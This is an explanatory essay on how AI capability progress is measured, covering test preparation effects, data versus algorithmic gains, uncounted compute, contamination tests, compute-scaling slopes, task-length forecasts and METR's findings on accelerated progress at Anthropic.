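A model's training date can affect its score through test preparation or through other changes, such as better architectures. Nobody can observe how much test preparation a model has had, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an intervention that gives all models the same amount. The part of the score gap between older and newer models that disappears after fine-tuning is the effect of preparation, and the part that remains is the effect of the other changes.

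This version of the analysis uses a more flexible curve for compute. Preparation accounts for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and everything else accounts for −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The standard error of that 0.0 is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about −6 to +6, so the analysis could have missed a moderate real improvement in mathematics.

The causal reading requires enough fine-tuning that earlier preparation no longer matters. It also assumes that practice after pretraining has about the same effect as mixing similar material into pretraining, and that preparation adds the same number of points to older and newer models.

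The fine-tuning settings could also have favoured the older models. The standard learning rate lowered the scores of several newer models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a smaller rate for those. To check, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The MMLU gap moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

A harder objection is that equal fine-tuning can hide real progress. Suppose a developer finds text that is unusually good at teaching mathematics. If every other model is then fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems, it may learn the same skills, and the analysis would count the discovery as test preparation. The objection is weaker for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that its practice questions are mostly reading comprehension. Such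 questions are unlikely to teach much of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

### Harder tests and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried five harder benchmarks, without changing the fine-tuning data to suit them.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | No |
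| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | Yes |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points | No |

Two thirds of the lead remained on MMLU-Pro and about four fifths on MATH Level 5. The remaining lead could be real progress, or the practice questions may have been a poor match for the tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

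Mertens and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 7.5 from MMLU-Pro. If a third of their shift came from test preparation, as in the ten-option version, the multiplier would be 3.8. If two thirds did, as in the four-option version, it would be 1.9. These figures are rough because most of the models in that regression had already been through post-training. But differences in test preparation can persist after post-training. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning cut these leads to 0.1 and 2.7.

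The best models kept some of their advantage after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the area between the best scores at each level of compute before November 2023 and the best scores overall. Fine-tuning shrank this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Developers had also made progress that a plot against training compute doesn't show. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, but it is about a ninth of the size and takes much less compute to run.

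The newest of the 56 models came out in June 2024, and none used as much as 10²⁴ FLOP, so the result may not hold for today's frontier models. Two later studies cover somewhat newer models, but neither compares generations at equal compute.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models, including Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) from 0.52 to 0.76. The rankings would be unrelated if only noise separated the equally prepared models, so real differences between them remain. But these models differ greatly in size and compute, so the agreement doesn't show that newer methods are better.

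Wang and Heckel compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, these versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same short course of reinforcement learning. It started with one solved example and continued on the test questions without their answers, where they rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Afterwards the gap had almost disappeared. Models that trained on half of the questions did about equally well on the other half, so they hadn't simply adapted to particular questions.

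Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. However, their equalising step is itself reinforcement learning, which also produced several of the improved versions, so the base model may have learned to reason better during the step. The result does show that a little training is enough to reproduce most of the published gains. One exception, a version distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent advantage.

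They also found that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably equalise reasoning models. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples from different reasoning datasets changed its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by more than 16 points. A gap measured after fine-tuning can therefore depend heavily on which dataset is used.

### Better text and better-aimed text

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. He compares Qwen3 with Llama 2, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup but is far less capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a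 child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth.

Millidge presents this as a view from experience, not a measurement. Qwen3's dataset is also larger as well as better targeted, so part of its lead would come from extra training compute. For a cleaner test, he suggests training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes roughly that experiment. The gains reported earlier, 12.0× from data and 3.7× from recipes, come to about 1.51× and 1.24× a year over six years. Most of the text collections are different selections from the same web crawl, and the experiment includes no synthetic data or expert-written material, so it leaves out much of what Millidge has in mind. The contribution of data could therefore be larger than these estimates.

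*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess that is consistent with this. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost about 600 times less to train. The essay attributes a factor of 8 to better data, a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it. These factors were chosen to multiply to the known total, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

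None of this separates the effect of generally better text from the effect of text that resembles the test, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes closer. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice examples from ten benchmarks, kept the top tenth by default, and removed text that overlapped with the test questions. They trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The targeted text gave a compute multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text and 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, which uses a strong general-purpose filter.

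Dividing 4.7 by 2.1 gives a multiplier of about 2.2 for the general-purpose filter, so explicit targeting adds about the same amount on a log scale. But the general-purpose filter is also partly tuned to benchmarks, because its designers tried many versions and kept those that scored well.

Targeting the ten benchmarks directly weakened the models' broader abilities. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, their models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained with the general-purpose filter. Targeting a wide range of tests can therefore improve results on untargeted tests too. Larger models also needed less filtering. Keeping the top 3% of text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the trend suggests keeping about 30% at 10²³.

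### Compute that the horizontal axis leaves out

As with DistilBERT, the saving from synthetic data can disappear once the larger model's compute is included. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10²³ FLOP on a trillion tokens written by a larger model with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If training the larger model took 10²⁵ FLOP, the small model's position on the axis depends on what one counts:

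| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Relative to the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Also generating the text | 3 × 10²³ | 3 |
| Also training the larger model | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 103 |

A compute multiplier based on the usual count could be 3 or 103 times too high, depending on which total suits the purpose. A company that already has the large model needs compute only for the new text and the new training run. Someone starting from nothing has to train both models, although the large one can be used to train many small ones.

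Distillation probably doesn't fully explain fast progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies still find high rates of progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

The effect of leaving out reinforcement learning compute is easier to bound. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, counting it divides the newer model's multiplier by 1 + r. Epoch AI lists a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on tests such as GPQA and MATH. If reinforcement learning added 10% to training compute, the corrected gain would be about 9×. If it doubled training compute, the gain would be 5×. The gain would disappear if reinforcement learning used nine times as much compute as pretraining.

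Uncounted compute can therefore exaggerate this gain without being its main cause. The bias grows if developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning each year, because the curve then keeps moving left even when their methods stay the same. If that share is larger for their biggest models, the curve also looks steeper.

### A test for inflated AIME scores

Leaked questions can also raise a curve. In the study that fitted capability boundaries, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released later could have seen its questions during training, while earlier ones could not. As a reference they used MATH-500, which is older than all the models. If scores on both tests are sigmoids in log compute, their log-odds should lie roughly on a straight line:

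log-odds of AIME score = α + β × log-odds of MATH-500 score + γ × P

P is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ means later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

Across 90 models, Zhang and colleagues found a positive shift with a p-value of 0.15. If there were no true shift, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. They conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated scores, but that modest contamination remains possible.

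Even a significant shift would have been hard to interpret. Later models may have improved at competition mathematics in particular, which would also make γ positive. On the other hand, leaked MATH-500 questions could raise the scores used for the prediction and hide a problem with AIME.

The comparison is also poorly suited to detecting training on the test task. Developers could train models on problems from earlier AIME competitions long before February 2025, so this training wouldn't begin at the date that separates the two groups.

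### Whether better data count as algorithmic progress

Gains from data aimed at the test count as algorithmic progress in the broad sense used for most capability curves. Even data that only teach a test's format can be useful, because someone who uses a model without further training benefits if it has already learned the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

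Better data doesn't count as algorithmic progress in the narrow sense, but the line between data and methods is blurry. Writing useful synthetic data requires a capable model and a good procedure for checking its output, and reinforcement learning works only if someone has built suitable tasks. An experiment can hold the text fixed and change the architecture, but when the new method is a way of producing text, it can't always separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

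For measuring capability, it matters more whether the gain extends beyond the test, as it did for the models trained on text chosen for 39 other benchmarks. The 7-point lead on MMLU, by contrast, disappeared when the question format changed. Comparing scores before and after all models receive the same fine-tuning would help distinguish the two kinds of gain, but most studies of released models have only the scores from before fine-tuning.

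## What a doubling of compute is worth, and the forecasts built on it

The capability gain from doubling training compute is the fitted slope times the logarithm of 2, which is 0.301 if the slope is per tenfold increase in compute and 0.693 if the slope is in natural logarithms.

Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.789 for MMLU-Pro, so a doubling of compute adds 0.789 × 0.301 = 0.24 to the log-odds. That raises a score of 50%, corrected for guessing, to 55.9%, a gain of about 6 points, but raises a corrected score of 90% only to 91.9%, a gain of about 2. The gains in raw score are a tenth smaller, because random guessing already scores 10%.

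Given the slope's standard error, doubling compute from a starting point of 50% could plausibly add anywhere from 3 to 9 points. The slopes for major developers imply a gain from 50% of 8.2 points for their smaller models and 3.5 for their larger ones, although overstated compute for the largest models may explain part of the difference.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

On the capability index, each doubling of compute adds the same number of units whatever the starting score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so a doubling adds 0.168 × 0.693 = 0.116 units. Covering the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 with unchanged methods would take 1.05/0.116, or about nine doublings, roughly 500 times as much compute. Using the lowest and highest slopes among the three Llama families instead gives about 6,300 times and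 190 times as much, respectively.

OpenAI used far fewer than nine doublings of compute. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4, and frontier compute growing 5× a year would have increased 48-fold in that time, or 5.6 doublings. GPT-5 probably also used less compute than GPT-4.5, so if the slope is right, better methods must have contributed the equivalent of at least 3.4 of the nine doublings.

Doubling compute adds roughly three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The conversion is approximate because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two models used to set the scale, had two versions with different capabilities. If compute grows 5× a year, that growth would add about 7 points annually, half of the 14 points a year that the frontier has gained since September 2024.

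### Longer tasks

Index units have no everyday meaning, so Ho and colleagues relate them to the length of the tasks that models can complete. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a sigmoid to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's task length, or time horizon, is the point where that curve passes 50%. Across the models with both measures, Ho and colleagues found

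task length in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives a task length of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, and the relationship explains 85% of the variation in log task length. A doubling of compute adds 0.116 units, which multiplies task length by exp(3.69 × 0.116), or about 1.5. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 4.2. Task length therefore grows as compute raised to the power 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62, so doubling task length takes about three times as much compute.

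Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated this power more directly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and got 0.454. They measured task length for the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For the Qwen models, they inferred it from benchmark scores.

| Source of the slope | Measure | Doubling of compute | Tenfold increase |
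|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, starting from 50% | +5.9 points | +18.8 points |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | +0.116 units | +0.39 units |
| Ho and colleagues | Task length | × 1.54 | × 4.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Task length | × 1.37 | × 2.8 |

Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from the choice of model families. Using only Ho and colleagues' slope for Llama 3.1 (0.12) gives a power of 0.44, almost the same as 0.454. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but both estimates rely on Llama 3.1's unusually low slope, which is itself in doubt.

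The conversion to task length also assumes that a unit of capability has the same effect on task length however a developer obtained it. The strongest models used to fit the formula are reasoning models. If training for reasoning increases the length of tasks a model can complete by more per unit of capability than extra pretraining does, then 1.54 is too high for a doubling of compute alone.

### Diminishing returns and the choice of scale

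The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that equal gains in capability require multiplying compute. Each doubling adds 0.116 units to the index, but the first doubling from 10²⁵ FLOP takes an extra 10²⁵ FLOP and the fourth takes an extra 8 × 10²⁵. A developer who pays by the FLOP therefore gains less capability from each additional dollar.

The usual reply is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale for capability. METR introduced task length partly because, unlike a test score, it has no maximum. On that scale, each doubling adds more than the last. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do one-hour tasks, and task length grows as compute to the power 0.62:

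| Training compute (FLOP) | Task length | Hours added by the doubling | Hours added per extra 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 hours | – | – |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 hours | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 hours | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 hours | 1.27 | 0.32 |

Both sides can find support in this table. The third column rises, so progress looks faster with every doubling, but the falling last column shows that each FLOP still yields less, as it must whenever the power is below 1.

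Whether the extra compute is worth its cost depends on how valuable longer tasks are. If a model's value rose in proportion to task length, the return per FLOP would fall. It would rise only if value grew faster than task length to the power 1.6 (or 2.2 with the lower estimate). That could happen if, say, a model that can do month-long projects replaces whole teams, while one that can do hour-long tasks only saves them some time. We can't tell from these slopes how fast value grows, because they measure only capability.

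Changing the scale can't explain a bend in the relationship between log task length and log compute, though. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker saw some levelling-off among the largest models. Part of it disappeared after they adjusted for Meta's training of every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little text for its size. A straight line then explained 95% of the variation within groups, and a curve with diminishing returns explained 97%. They regard this as weak evidence of diminishing returns, because they had only 30 data points from two model families.

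### Forecasts if compute growth slows

Mertens and colleagues attribute most frontier progress to compute and conclude that progress may slow considerably if compute growth does. The size of the slowdown depends on whether methods would keep improving at the same rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that they wouldn't. In their model, task length depends on effective compute, and researchers improve methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Ideas may also get harder to find. After an initial adjustment, the model gives

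growth in task length = 0.454 × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Growth here means growth in the logarithm. r is how fast methods improve relative to the growth of experimental compute, and the equation assumes that experiments and training keep constant shares of total compute. If compute growth halves, progress in methods and the growth of task length also halve.

Doubling the compute for only the final training run, with methods fixed, multiplies task length by 1.37. If the compute for experiments doubles too, methods also improve. At OpenAI, total research compute and task length grew at nearly the same rate from 2019 to 2025, so in this model doubling all research compute eventually doubles task length.

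If training also works better at larger scale, as in the steeper curves found in small experiments, the result falls between constant and proportional progress. The next table returns to the case where growth in training compute slows from 5× to 2.5× a year and methods initially contribute 2.8× a year. The middle row assumes that the multiplier includes a factor of compute to the power 0.2, as in the invented example of a steeper curve. The last column assumes that task length grows as effective compute to the power 0.62. Before the slowdown, effective compute grows 14× a year and task length doubles every 5.1 months.

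| What happens to methods | Growth from methods | Growth in effective compute | Fall in log growth | Doubling time of task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues unchanged | 2.8× | 7.0× | 26% | 6.9 months |
| Part of the gain needs larger training runs | 2.4× | 6.1× | 32% | 7.4 months |
| Progress slows in proportion to compute | 1.8× | 4.5× | 43% | 8.9 months |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

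The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits progress in methods. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model also assumes that AI systems won't do enough research to speed up progress without more compute. If they did, methods could improve faster while compute growth slowed, and the delays would shrink or vanish.

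METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of task length somewhat, that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms, and that AI would probably automate much AI research once task lengths reached tens of hours. It also noted that distant forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting level. OpenAI's o1 had a task length of 39 minutes, which was eight doublings short of one month, or 4.8 years at the past rate. Overstating o1's task length by half would shift that date by only about four months, while a doubling time 30% longer would shift it by 1.4 years.

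### Sigmoids in calendar time

Some forecasters fit a sigmoid to capability over time rather than compute. Its slope combines the effects of compute growth and better methods. If they measure capability by task length, which has no maximum, the sigmoid's ceiling is a prediction that progress will stop.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's task lengths for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had found steady exponential growth, with task lengths doubling every seven months. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

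Their sigmoid has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time. An error of 5 minutes is trivial for GPT-5 but longer than the task length that Ho and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4, so the fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models.

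Later models have exceeded the simple sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid that starts from zero levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. Ho and colleagues' formula gives about 1.8 hours for o3 and Grok 4, which came out shortly before and after the June 2025 inflection point, so the ceiling should be about 3.6 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimate for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR's range for the best public models in early 2026 was 5 to 61 hours.

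Even the bottom of that range is above the estimated ceiling. The newer figures come from a revised set of tasks, and METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, but neither problem seems large enough to reduce 12 hours to 3.6.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, which is harder to test. It multiplies a sigmoid for base models by a term containing a second sigmoid for reasoning. When one technology levels off, the next can take over, so successive breakthroughs can look like steady exponential growth until they stop. The fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and its projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026.

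In the model, neither of the two factors can double again after June 2026, so task length can grow less than fourfold without a new breakthrough. By the rough conversion above, the five-point rise in the record on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 corresponds to about one doubling of task length, which the model still allows. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found no sign of a plateau in METR's evaluations of public models that month. They also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so it will be hard to tell whether task length stays within the fourfold limit.

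### Faster progress in 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress is speeding up by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's task length, and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

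The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at these tasks and no tools, and developers haven't done much reinforcement learning for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

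These tests plot capability against time, so they can't separate the effects of compute and methods. Reasoning models brought more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within a few months of one another. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting essay, predicts that the faster pace will be temporary because developers can increase reinforcement learning quickly while it uses a small share of their compute. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as their total compute.

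METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to separating the two, because METR's staff saw internal data on training compute as well as scores for unreleased models. They worked at the company for eleven weeks and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimates, in findings quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

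The return on a doubling makes that conclusion plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. If a point means roughly the same on both indices, compute alone could explain the extra 14 points only with nearly five more doublings a year, so training compute would have to be growing more than a hundredfold annually instead of 5×.

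Ruling out training compute still leaves several possible causes of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of it but considers that figure very uncertain. More compute for experiments could also have sped up improvements in methods. METR estimated the change in the rate of progress but didn't publish a slope or a compute multiplier, so its result doesn't show how much of the total progress comes from compute.

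The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's analysis choices, and an estimate of 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

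Part of the gain could also be a one-time jump from Claude Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic's previous best. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the index gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of task length, from 12 hours to 87. If task length grows as training compute to the power 0.62, that gain would take about 24 times as much compute with unchanged methods. If compute grew by less, better methods would account for the rest. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits METR's data well.

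*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its models' scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, unless compute or some other bottleneck holds research back.
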